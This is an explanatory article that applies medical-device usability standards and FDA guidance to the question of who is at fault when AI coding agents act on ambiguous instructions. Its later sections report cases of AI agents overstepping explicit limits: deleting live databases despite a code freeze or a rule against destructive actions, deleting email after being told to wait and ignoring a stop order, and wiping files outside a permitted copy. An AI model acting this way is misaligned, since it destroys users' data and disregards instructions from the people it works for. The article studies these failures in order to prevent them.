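# Operator error and design failure when AI follows ambiguous instructions

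## What use error and ambiguous instructions are

Operator error is a mistake by the person instructing a system, and design failure is a fault in the product that carries out the instruction. The two are hard to tell apart when an AI system acts on everyday language. Suppose a programmer tells an AI coding tool to "delete the old branch" (a branch is a separate line of work inside a shared code project). Two branches fit that description. One holds a feature the programmer finished last month, and the other holds a colleague's half-done work that nobody has touched since spring. The tool deletes the colleague's work, and it is unclear whether the programmer or the tool's design is at fault.

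The programmer could have typed the branch's name, or the tool could have listed both branches and asked which one the programmer meant. Makers of medical devices are familiar with this kind of dispute, because a nurse who sets a pump wrongly can kill a patient. They use usability engineering, which treats predictable user mistakes as problems for the designer. Its vocabulary comes mainly from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) usability standard, IEC 62366-1; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) risk-management standard, ISO 14971; and a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of these documents covers coding tools, so only their reasoning applies here. Some of it applies easily, because ISO (2019) counts damage to property as harm and lists data as an example of property, so a lost branch is a harm.

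### Four terms from the device standards

IEC (2015) defines a *use error* as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in mmol/l into a device that uses mg/dl. The term assigns no blame. IEC notes that a use error can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings, and that users may not know they have made one. A malfunction that produces an unexpected result is not a use error.

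*Normal use* is operation according to the instructions, or according to generally accepted practice if a device comes without any. IEC includes use errors in normal use, and calls normal use without any use error *correct use*. In an example task from Medtec China, a patient has to shake an injection pen for ten seconds to activate the drug. A patient who shakes it for ten seconds and one who loses count and stops after five are both using the pen normally, but only the first is using it correctly.

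The amended wording of IEC (2020) defines *abnormal use* as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that both violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the user interface. The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator to keep them from going off.

Under the second half of the definition, calling an act abnormal use also requires a judgment about the design. Medtec China describes a patient's relative who deliberately changes the settings on a ventilator, knowing that only a technologist should. The article does not class this as abnormal use, because a user login would easily have prevented it. By the same test, the technician's act is abnormal only if the maker could not reasonably have built alarms that resist switching off. The Johner Institute says it does not know why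 the committees put controllability into the definition, but the effect is that a maker cannot excuse itself by pointing to the user's intent alone.

It also leaves a gap, which is Medtec China's main complaint, because the relative's act is plainly not normal use either. IEC partly closes the gap with a note that an intended but erroneous action counts as a use error unless it is abnormal use. The note covers honest mistakes but fits the relative less well, since the relative knowingly broke the rule.

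*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* comes from ISO 14971. It means use that the maker did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether the user is a lay person or a professional. ISO adds that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A family that shares one single-use lancet for blood tests, against the printed instructions, is the Johner Institute's example. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase with a definition of its own.)

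According to the Johner Institute, IEC 62366-1 is based on a "good user" who forgets, misreads or misunderstands, while ISO 14971 also covers the user who knowingly ignores the instructions, if that behavior is foreseeable.

| What the user does | IEC 62366-1 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use | Inside | Inside, as intended use |
| Use error | Inside | Inside if foreseeable, as misuse |
| Abnormal use that is foreseeable | Outside | Inside, as misuse |
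| Abnormal use that is not foreseeable | Outside | Outside |

A maker can use the process in IEC 62366-1 to identify the risks of abnormal use, but the process does not assess or reduce them. It is therefore slightly too strong to call abnormal use "outside" the standard.

### What the FDA changed in August 2026

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defined abnormal use differently from IEC's standard. It reserved the term for intentional acts or omissions that reflect "violative or reckless use or sabotage" and that interface design could not reasonably control. The agency issued a revised edition on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the revised edition, like IEC's standard, treats use as abnormal when the user knowingly and deliberately departs from normal use, by acting or failing to act, and the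 manufacturer has no reasonable way left to control the risk through the interface.

The old test depended on the character of the conduct, while the new one depends on whether the conduct departed from normal use, a term the FDA defines for the first time in this guidance, and whether the maker could still have added a reasonable interface control. A nurse who knowingly but not recklessly skips a step to save time fits the new wording more readily than the old. Medtec China's article, which predates the revision, read the FDA's term as narrower than IEC's and urged IEC to adopt it, but the FDA moved closer to IEC instead.

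The revision probably has little practical effect. FDA officials had promised only minor updates for consistency at a public briefing in July (*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, 2026). Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the revision as harmonization that leaves the agency's core expectations unchanged.

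The programmer's case is classified the same way under the old wording and the new. The tool is meant for short requests in plain language, and the programmer did not deliberately break any rule, so this is normal use. The request led to a result the programmer did not expect, so it looks like a use error. However, IEC excludes malfunctions, and it is unclear whether this case is one. If the tool had deleted a branch that nobody could call old, that would be a malfunction, and the programmer would have made no error. But the tool acted on a reading that the request allowed. The FDA's 2016 definition of use error handles such mixed cases better, because it excludes only results "caused solely by device failure".

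### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Researchers classify human errors by what went wrong in the person's thinking or action. In a *slip*, the plan is sound but the execution goes wrong, as when the programmer copies the right branch name but pastes an earlier item from the clipboard. In a *lapse*, the person forgets something, such as that the colleague's branch exists. In a *mistake*, in the narrow sense, the person does what they planned, but the plan rests on a false belief, such as that the tool always asks before it deletes.

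An earlier edition of the IEC standard included a taxonomy like this, but the 2015 edition dropped it. The Johner Institute reports that this was partly because the classes were hard to apply, and people kept arguing over whether the user who entered mmol/l had been inattentive or had not known the difference. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. A paragraph in the manual may correct a false belief about when the tool prompts the user, but it won't prevent a wrong paste. A prompt that shows the branch's name and its last author could catch all three errors.

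### The parts of the system and the parties behind it

The "tool" in the story has several parts, which different companies may supply. The *model* is the trained AI system that reads the request and works out what to do next. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. The *harness* is the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its actions and determines when to ask the user. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that joins them: the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is complete. Depending on its settings, a harness may ask for confirmation before every action, allow low-risk edits without asking, or run everything unattended. In the branch case, the model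 picked a branch, and the harness ran the deletion without asking the programmer.

The *developer* makes the model, the *deployer* offers it in a product or puts it to work, and the *user* gives the instruction. Some AI companies call the deployer the "operator" in their documents, which can be confusing because "operator error" refers only to the user's errors. One party can fill two roles, as when a programmer who sets up an agent at home is both deployer and user.

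Device law has no exact counterpart to the deployer, but the standards define two similar roles. ISO treats anyone who modifies a device independently of the original maker, and then offers it under their own name, as the manufacturer of the modified device. A company that wraps another firm's model in its own harness and sells the result under its own brand is much like that manufacturer, so it should answer the questions put to a designer. A company that only gives its staff a finished tool is closer to what IEC calls the responsible organization, such as a hospital, which is accountable for how people use and maintain the equipment.

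An agent's *user interface* also includes more than the box where the user types. The IEC's definition covers every means by which user and device interact, including the documentation, and Research Collective lists device logic among the examples in the FDA's revised definition. On that reading, the way an agent resolves an unclear request is part of the interface, and so something a designer can improve.

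### What an instruction can leave open

Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it does not fully state the *action* (what operation to perform), the *target* (which object to perform it on) or the *scope* (how broad or destructive the operation may be).

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives an example of an open action. A user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just reporting it, and the agent pays. The branch case has a clear action but an open target. Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS incident of 2026 as an example of open scope. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its live systems. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the live database that car-rental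 businesses relied on, along with its backups.

An agent can get the target of an instruction wrong but its scope right, or the reverse. It misses the target if it deletes the wrong one of two branches, and it exceeds the scope if it deletes the right branch with a command that also deletes other branches. Naming the branch more carefully prevents the first error but does little about the second.

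Writers often use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" interchangeably, but She and colleagues distinguish them. An expression is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. An instruction is underspecified if it and its context together do not settle what the user wants. "Delete the old branch" is ambiguous if it could refer to two branches, but it is not underspecified if the programmer has just spent ten minutes discussing only one of them. "Rename this branch" has one plain meaning, but it is underspecified unless the context supplies the new name. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, instead treats ambiguous and missing information as two forms of underspecification.

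Context is the more useful test for judging a case because it depends on what information the agent had when it acted. An agent that ignores a conversation that resolves the ambiguity has failed in a different way from one that had no information to resolve it.

An instruction can also be clear but wrong. If the programmer accidentally types the full name of the colleague's branch, the wording doesn't reveal the error. *Misinstruction* covers this case as well as ambiguous and incomplete instructions. It does not cover another example from She and colleagues, in which a user asks an agent to request $30 from someone and the agent sends that person $30 instead. The user said exactly what they wanted, so the failure is entirely the system's.

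### Three questions inside "whose fault?"

People who ask whose fault the deletion was may be asking what caused the harm, who should change something, or who should pay. These questions can have different answers.

Harm usually has several causes. The colleague's work would have survived if the programmer had named the branch, if the model had mentioned the other branch that fit the instruction, if the harness had paused before deleting, or if someone had kept a backup. Each omission was a cause in the ordinary sense that the harm would not have happened without it, but listing the causes does not rank them.

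Whoever can prevent the next case should make the change, even if they contributed little to this one. Telling one programmer to write better instructions protects one project, for as long as that programmer remembers. A confirmation step in the harness protects everyone who uses the harness, though it adds a question each time. Device makers have a set procedure for this choice, which starts with the design and leaves user warnings for last.

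Who should pay for a loss depends on contract and law, not on the engineering documents. The FDA said in 2016 that its guidance documents do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities. Under the terms of service, a programmer may have to absorb the loss even though the deployer clearly ought to add a confirmation step. A deployer may also have promised to compensate customers for deletions that no reasonable redesign would have stopped.

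## How medical-device makers trace a user's mistake to the design

Device makers look for a design fault behind a user's mistake, a practice they took from military aviation, where psychologists studied crashes during the Second World War.

### From bomber cockpits to infusion pumps

In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, then a graduate student, became the first psychologist at the US Army Air Force's Aero Medical Lab in Dayton, Ohio. According to the Association for Psychological Science, an early problem there was the alarming number of B-17 bombers that crashed on landing. Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. A pilot who reached for the flaps after touching down could pull up the wheels instead.

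A comparison with another aircraft suggested that the cockpit was the cause. The C-47, a transport plane, had the same two controls, but they were farther apart and worked in very different ways. C-47 pilots were not pulling up their wheels after landing, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). If carelessness were the whole explanation, pilots of both planes should have made the mistake. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because bomber and transport crews flew different missions, but Chapanis went on to change the B-17's controls. He put a small rubber-tired wheel on the gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The change virtually eliminated the confusion, and shape-coded controls became standard around the world after the war.

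Hospitals faced the same issue with infusion pumps. A nurse programs the rate at which a pump delivers a drug or fluid to a patient, and a wrong number can be fatal. In 2010 the FDA launched an initiative to improve the pumps, after receiving about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them from 2005 through 2009. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those years. These counts cover software defects and mechanical and electrical failures as well as confusing interfaces, and a report does not establish what caused an injury, so the counts don't show how many of the problems began with a user's error.

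### Listing users, settings and tasks

The FDA laid out its version of the procedure in 2016. The August 2026 revision kept the process but changed some terms. For example, Emergo by UL notes that "risk control measures" replaced "risk management measures".

The maker starts by describing the device's users, the setting where they will use it and its interface. Relevant user traits include eyesight, dexterity, memory, literacy and emotional state. The setting might be dim, too noisy for users to hear an alarm, or crowded with several models of the same device. These descriptions are meant to keep the maker from designing for an ideal user. People with diabetes, for instance, may have eye or nerve damage from the disease, so many buyers of a glucose meter with a tiny display would have trouble using it.

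The maker then breaks the use of the device into tasks. For a handheld glucose meter, the FDA lists seven: insert the test strip, lance a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the value, interpret it and decide what to do. The last two happen in the user's head, but the maker still has to consider how they could go wrong. For each task, the maker works out which errors users might make, what could cause them, what harm could follow, and how to make the errors less likely or the harm less severe.

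Some of these tasks are *critical*, meaning that doing them wrongly or not at all would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user. Harm includes compromised medical care. The list of critical tasks determines what the maker has to test at the end.

### Predicting errors and ranking them by severity

To predict errors, a team can do a *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which it starts with each step of use, imagines how the step could fail and works out the consequences. It can also do a *fault tree analysis*, in which it starts with a hazard and works back to the errors that could produce it. The team might include a patient or clinician who knows the device, a design engineer and a human-factors specialist.

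Makers should also look for use errors that have already occurred with their own and competitors' products. The FDA points them to customer complaints, their own sales and training staff, and public records such as the agency's database of adverse events. Makers should include any known use error that applies to the new device in its risk analysis.

Use errors often surprise analysts, so the agency wants makers to supplement desk work by watching people handle mock-ups and prototypes while the design is still easy to change. These early trials, called *formative evaluations*, can be informal. Participants may think aloud, and the maker may recruit its own employees, though they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticize it.

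ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For use errors, the FDA considers severity the more meaningful guide to what needs fixing, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors come to light only when somebody watches people use the device. Any probability assigned to an error nobody has seen would be a guess, and a maker could use a low guess to justify leaving a dangerous control unchanged. Severity is easier to judge because it depends mostly on what the device can do to a patient. For example, a pharmacologist can predict the effect of a tenfold overdose without knowing how often nurses will program one.

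This approach gives a maker with fifty potentially fatal errors on its list little help in deciding which to tackle first. The FDA's later draft guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), defines use-related risk as a combination of probability, occurrence and severity. But the definition of a critical task depends on severity alone, so a maker cannot drop a potentially fatal error from the analysis just because it seems rare.

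### The order of risk controls

Once the maker has found a dangerous error, it has to choose a remedy. Following ISO 14971, the FDA ranks remedies in three levels by preference.

| Level | What it does | Examples from the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Removes the hazard or the chance of error, or makes the error less likely | Connectors that fit only the right part; removing a feature that users select by mistake; automating a step that people get wrong; more readable displays |
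| Protective measures | Block the error or alert the user in time | Physical guards; software interlocks; a warning screen before the device proceeds; a low-battery alert |
| Information for safety | Tells or teaches the user how to avoid the error | Warnings in the manual; training |

Warnings appear at two of these levels. A screen that stops the user at the moment of action is a protective measure, while a caution in the manual is only information. Information and training come last because they depend on the user's memory. The manual may not be at hand when the user needs it, and people forget what they learned in training.

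One of the FDA's hypothetical cases involves a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood with a fluid called dialysate. A user connects the fresh and used dialysate to the wrong ports because the containers look alike and all the connectors are identical. The result could be toxic. The FDA suggests giving each port its own type of connector, which makes the wrong connection impossible, and it lists no user test for that remedy. It also suggests more distinctive labels, but these work only if users look at them, so the maker has to test them with users.

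A maker should still improve the manual and the training unless a design change removes the error completely. But after a bad test result, the FDA accepts a promise of clearer instructions or "additional training" only if new test data show that the change reduces the risk enough.

Protective measures also have weaknesses. In *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, Strigini and Gadala (2020) discuss a user who ignores a warning symbol and lets a portable device run out of power. IEC's guidance attributes the error to a symbol that did not attract enough attention. But the user may have seen the symbol and learned from earlier false alarms to ignore it. A more insistent symbol could then make things worse. Very reliable alarms, on the other hand, lead users to stop watching for dangers that the alarm does not detect. Strigini and Gadala cite a review of medical devices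 in which effects of this kind affected as much as 6 to 11% of users' decisions.

They worry more broadly that the standards have shifted blame from users to interface designers and left other causes unexamined. An algorithm's accuracy, a hospital's policies and the user's workload can all contribute to an error that seems to come from a badly designed screen. This is a fair warning for anyone who applies the device procedure to another kind of product. An investigator who looks only at the screen can miss a design fault elsewhere, such as an alarm that goes off too often.

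### Testing the final design

When the design is final, the maker runs a *human factors validation test*. People who represent the intended users perform every critical task with the finished device, in conditions close to real use. Several FDA rules keep the test from making the device look better than it is. Participants work without help and do not think aloud. They may consult the manual if real users would have it, but nobody tells them to. If real users would receive training, participants receive the same training and then take a break of an hour to a day or more, so that they have time to forget some of it. The maker's employees can take part only in rare cases.

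The agency recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and lay people who use the same pump count as two groups, so the recommended minimum is 30. Adults and children also count as separate groups.

The number 15 is based on a 2003 study by Faulkner, which the FDA summarizes. Sixty people with varying computer experience used one piece of software. For each sample size, Faulkner took 100 samples of these users and calculated what share of the software's known problems the users in each sample had found.

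| Participants in sample | Lowest share found | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Groups of five participants did well on average, but the worst group missed almost half the problems. Even the worst group of 15 found 90%. Doubling the group size to 30 raised the average share of problems found by less than two percentage points.

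The FDA has doubts about calculating a correct sample size. Published estimates assume that each problem has a fixed, known chance of appearing, which is the same for every participant, and that running into one problem does not affect the chance of running into another. According to the FDA, none of these assumptions "reflects the real world". Users differ in skill and experience, and subtle problems are harder to find than obvious ones.

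Even if the assumptions held, a test with 15 participants would miss many rare errors. If each user has a probability *p* of making a certain error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 15 participants, the chance is about 96% for an error that one user in five makes, 54% for one in twenty and 14% for one in a hundred. A maker would need about 230 participants for a 90% chance of seeing the one-in-a-hundred error at least once. Faulkner's high averages are compatible with this because they are the shares of known problems found in a single program, and many of those problems may have been common.

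A test in which 15 people make no errors is therefore decent evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and warns that some devices need more. It treats the test as a way to find the causes of errors and sets no maximum error rate. Strigini and Gadala note that a single session, often with first-time users, is unlikely to reveal errors that develop with habit, such as relying too much on an alarm. Those errors may appear only after the product is on sale.

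### Finding the root cause

After the test, the maker investigates every use error and every *close call*, in which a participant goes wrong but recovers before any harm occurs. Observation alone is not enough, so an interviewer also questions the participants. The interviewer begins with open questions about the whole device, because a participant who made no errors may still describe a confusing screen that could have caused one. The interviewer then goes through each error, which the participant may not have noticed, and asks what happened and how. The answers help the maker identify which part of the interface was involved.

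Sometimes the test causes the error. In one of the FDA's examples, a participant does not check a component's expiration date because they do not expect expired parts in a test. The agency accepts that explanation, but many such explanations in one report suggest that the test was unrealistic, and the maker may have to repeat it.

If a real error could cause serious harm, the maker can redesign the interface and test it again, or justify the remaining risk. To justify the risk, it has to show that no practical change would reduce it further and that the device's benefits outweigh it. A plan to fix the flaw in the next version is not acceptable.

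In the first example, which is hypothetical, American users enter patients' weights in pounds, but the device records only kilograms. A patient who weighs 70 kg is about 154 lb, so a dose based on the number 154 would be 2.2 times too high. The possible root cause the FDA gives is that the user could not tell which unit the device accepted. An investigator who stopped at "the user entered the wrong unit" would miss this. The FDA suggests making the unit more noticeable and then testing the change. This is a fairly mild remedy, since a hurried user can overlook a prominent label too. Making the user choose the unit would depend less on attention but would add a step.

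The second hypothetical case concerns an infusion set, the tubing that carries fluid from a pump to a patient. Three participants start to purge the tubing before disconnecting it from the patient, and the observers cannot tell why. In interviews, the three say the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. All five suggest improvements. The maker revises the screen and runs the test again. Nobody makes the error or reports confusion, and no new problems appear. A maker that counted only failures would have missed the two participants who were confused but made no error, and would have had less reason to suspect the screen.

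The third example ends without a redesign. Several participants in a test of a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before lancing a finger. In interviews, they say they read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but "that's just not how I do it." The FDA accepts the remaining risk, reasoning that further changes to the interface would probably not reduce the error and that the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. The interviews make this conclusion more credible because they rule out the obvious design explanation, that users had missed or misunderstood the instruction, though they do not prove that no design could change the habit.

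Lin, Vicente and Doyle (2001), in *Patient Safety, Potential Adverse Drug Events, and Medical Device Design*, redesigned the interface of a commercial pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Nurses who programmed both versions made fewer errors and worked faster with the new interface. The study measured programming in a test, so it is more direct evidence that design causes some errors than that redesign saves lives.

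### What makers send to the FDA

Makers keep much of this work in their own files. On 29 May 2026 the FDA issued separate guidance on what they should submit before selling a device, and it took effect on 1 August. FDA officials explained at a town hall in July how a maker works through up to four decision points:

- **A.** Is the submission for a change to an existing device? If not, the maker goes straight to C.
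- **B.** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labeling? If not, the device is in Category 1, and a conclusion with a short summary is enough.
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the change add or affect any? If not, the device is in Category 2, and the maker explains why.
- **D.** Given the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls, should the maker submit a new validation test? If so, the device is in Category 3 and needs a full report. If not, it is in Category 2.

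Point D is new. Under the 2022 draft, a "yes" at point C led straight to Category 3 (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*). Now a new single-use lancet can stay in Category 2 even though it involves critical tasks, because its interface is simple and similar to those already on the market.

The FDA uses an implanted infusion pump to illustrate the difference between Category 2 and Category 3. If the maker enlarges the drug reservoir but doesn't change the programming, the pump is in Category 2 because no critical task changes. Replacing the programmer's monochrome screen with a color touchscreen and new icons puts the pump in Category 3, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of use errors.

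Specialists disagree about the practical effect. *Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA Submission*, an article from the consultancy humanfactors.ca, describes the new step as giving makers more flexibility. It also lists circumstances that favor testing, including novel features and new recalls or complaints traced to use error. Lenz expects less relief because, in Lenz's experience, FDA reviewers want to see test results anyway, and with the updated submission form the subject comes up in every review, so more devices may end up needing a study. The category affects only what the maker submits. FDA officials confirmed at the town hall that it does not lower the standard of testing.

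The agency's example of Category 1 would be a poor guide for AI agents. In it, a maker improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, leaves the interface unchanged, and needs to send only a short statement. When a developer replaces the model inside an agent, the text box may look the same, but the new model may interpret the same request differently, which would change how the product works for the user.

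### The circularity objection

The usability process does not try to control abnormal use. A deliberate violation counts as abnormal only if the maker had no further reasonable way to control the risk through the interface, so someone must have ruled out a design fault before calling the use abnormal. If the maker then uses that label to prove that the design was not at fault, the argument is circular.

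The Johner Institute finds three conditions in the definition. The first two, that the user acted knowingly and that the act violated normal use, concern the user, and only the third, controllability, concerns the product. A maker may be tempted to check only the first two. Strigini and Gadala find some encouragement for this shortcut in IEC's own text, which suggests identifying abnormal use through an interview after the test. The interview can establish whether the user understood the proper use and consciously decided against it, but not whether a better design was available.

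Strigini and Gadala give the example of a user who finds a monitor's alarms dangerously distracting and sets the alarm limits wider than is ideal for the patient. The patient then deteriorates without setting off an alarm. The user chose the limits deliberately, so the interview would point to abnormal use. Yet the user may have been trying to keep the patient safe, and the maker could have reduced false alarms. They conclude that the usability process should cover such cases.

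The best reply is to settle the third condition first, without relying on the label "abnormal use". Engineers can determine whether a login, an interlock or a better alarm was feasible by comparing similar products and by building and testing a prototype. They can then apply the label as a conclusion from that evidence. The wording in IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020) fits this reading, because the risk has to be beyond any "further" reasonable control, and a maker that skipped the obvious controls cannot meet that condition.

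The reply leaves room for dispute over what is reasonable, as the skipped disinfectant wipe shows. IEC gives deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use, and the participants who skipped the wipe fit that description well. The FDA instead treated this as a use error and accepted the remaining risk. The maker changes nothing either way, but under the FDA's approach it must argue that further redesign would not help. Someone else can challenge that argument, for instance by packing a wipe with every lancet and observing whether people use it.

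The same order of questions applies when a programmer knowingly switches off an agent's confirmation prompts against the manual's advice. Before anyone calls this abnormal use, they need to check whether the harness could reasonably have kept the prompt for deletions.

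## Establishing what was asked and what the AI did

After an incident with an AI agent, an investigator can interview the user, just as an interviewer can ask participants in a device test what went wrong. But the best evidence of what the agent did is whatever record the harness stored, and press accounts of these incidents usually leave out most of it.

### What the record should contain

| Item | What to collect | What it can settle |
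|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words | Whether they fit more than one reading |
| Earlier messages and standing rules | The conversation, settings files and general prohibitions | Whether something outside the sentence had already resolved the question or forbidden the action |
| The model's view | The text and file listings the model received just before it acted | Whether the model had the information it needed |
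| Permissions | The folders, accounts and passwords within the agent's reach | Why a wrong action could do so much damage |
| Actions | Every command with its time and result | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Questions and warnings | What the user saw and how they answered | Whether the user had a real chance to prevent the harm |
| Recovery | Backups, version histories and what they restored | How much of the loss was permanent |

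The exact wording of a request matters because people tidy it up when they retell it. A programmer who typed "delete the old branch" may later recall typing "delete my old branch", and the changed word removes the ambiguity.

The chat history that a user sees may differ from the text the model received. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness may replace the older messages with a summary. The user can then scroll up and read a rule that is no longer in the model's input. An investigator therefore needs the input that the harness sent to the model for the step in question.

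The record should also identify which model was running and which company supplied each part. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that wiped a developer's files after a safety system automatically switched it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch may have contributed to the accident, and a user who knew only the model they had picked would have named the wrong one. Reporters can also misidentify the companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates the coding tool Cursor, but Anthropic supplied only the model.

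A log of commands can leave out much of what an agent did. If the agent writes a cleanup script and runs it, the log may hold a single line for an action that deletes thousands of files, so the script belongs in the record too. Ideally, someone copies the whole record before anyone repairs the damage or asks the agent to explain what it did, since either step can overwrite evidence or add to it.

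### Five kinds of incident

With the record in hand, an investigator can sort the incident by where the instruction and the result came apart.

- *Ambiguous instruction.* The words fit several readings, and the agent acted on one the user did not mean. "Delete the old branch" is an example.
- *Broken instruction.* The words and standing rules were clear, and the agent did something that they forbade or did not include.
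- *Wrong instruction.* The agent did what the words asked, but the user asked for the wrong thing, for example by pasting in the name of the colleague's branch.
- *Misleading surroundings.* The instruction was clear, but a file, folder or message made one thing look like another, and the agent acted on the appearance.
- *Disabled safeguard.* The user knowingly switched off a protection that would have prevented the harm.

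Investigators can test whether the wording was at fault by rewriting the instruction as well as anyone could have written it at the time, then asking whether the harm would still have happened. If it would, the wording was not the problem, and the investigator should look at the agent or its surroundings. Reviewing the information available to the model helps to tell those two apart. For example, a folder that looked like a copy but was not would point to the surroundings.

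Some incidents belong under two headings. For example, a programmer might turn off the confirmation prompts in the morning and type an ambiguous request in the afternoon. The record should list both actions, because different changes would prevent them.

### Sorting the public cases

PocketOS, the car-rental software company in Ji and colleagues' example of an open scope, lost its live database in April 2026. The company had given a routine task to Cursor's agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the agent was troubleshooting a staging environment when it found a token, a kind of password for the company's infrastructure. Mallett reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, at first reported that three months of reservations were gone, but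 the company recovered its data two days later.

The task alone left the scope open. But Crane says the agent was also under a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and that nobody had given permission. If so, the rule settled what the task left open, and the agent broke it. Mallett gives only Crane's side. The text of the rule would show how firmly it applied and whether PocketOS or Cursor's maker wrote it.

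Two months earlier, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had lost email in a similar way. On 23 February, she connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting email and continued after she told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

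Yue called this a "rookie mistake", and in one sense she was right, because she had wrongly assumed that success with a small inbox would carry over to a large one. But her instruction has only one reading, and the product did what she had told it not to do, so this is another case of a broken instruction. That is true even if compression removed the rule. In that case the model no longer had the rule to follow, and the fault lies in how the harness manages memory.

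The third case is the most detailed but has the weakest sourcing. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyzes historical data on stock options. Cross quotes the order as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 Windows *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

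When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 were due for deletion, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the error to a script the agent had written, which did not recognize the junctions. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, its local version history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore the files.

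The developer described all this on Reddit and took most of the blame there. The discussion ran to more than 1,400 replies, and a bot that summarized it reported unanimous agreement that the developer had ignored basic development practice. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has the subheading "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", where "FAFO" is slang for bringing trouble on oneself. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* singles out the complaint that the developer had no remote backup.

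A remote backup would have made the loss much smaller, but it would not have kept the script inside the copy. The order was clear, but the junctions led the agent to violate it. That may not excuse the agent, because junctions are a standard feature of Windows and a script can check for them before it deletes anything. An investigator would also want to know who created the junctions, since the agent would have even less excuse if it had created them in an earlier job. The only source for the incident is a Reddit post, since deleted, which Cross describes as not independently verified.

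According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in November to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message admitting that it had deleted files, including his final syllabus for fall 2026 and his constitutional law notes from 2023. It had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, and had not made the edits he wanted. Claude suggested restoring the files through Dropbox, and Baude recovered everything that way.

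A request to update page numbers does not include deleting a syllabus on any reading, so the AI appears to have broken the instruction. The reason is still unknown. Cross points out that neither the model nor the interface is public, and that the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than Baude intended.

The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025, and agents have changed a lot since. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a code freeze, meaning no further changes without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame Lemkin. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases.

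| Case | What the user asked | What the agent did | Kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Make no changes | Deleted a live database | Broken instruction | Why the agent acted |
| Yue, February 2026 | Suggest deletions, then wait | Deleted email | Broken instruction | Whether compression removed the rule |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Do a routine task, with no destructive actions unless permitted | Deleted the live database | Broken instruction | What the rule said and who wrote it |
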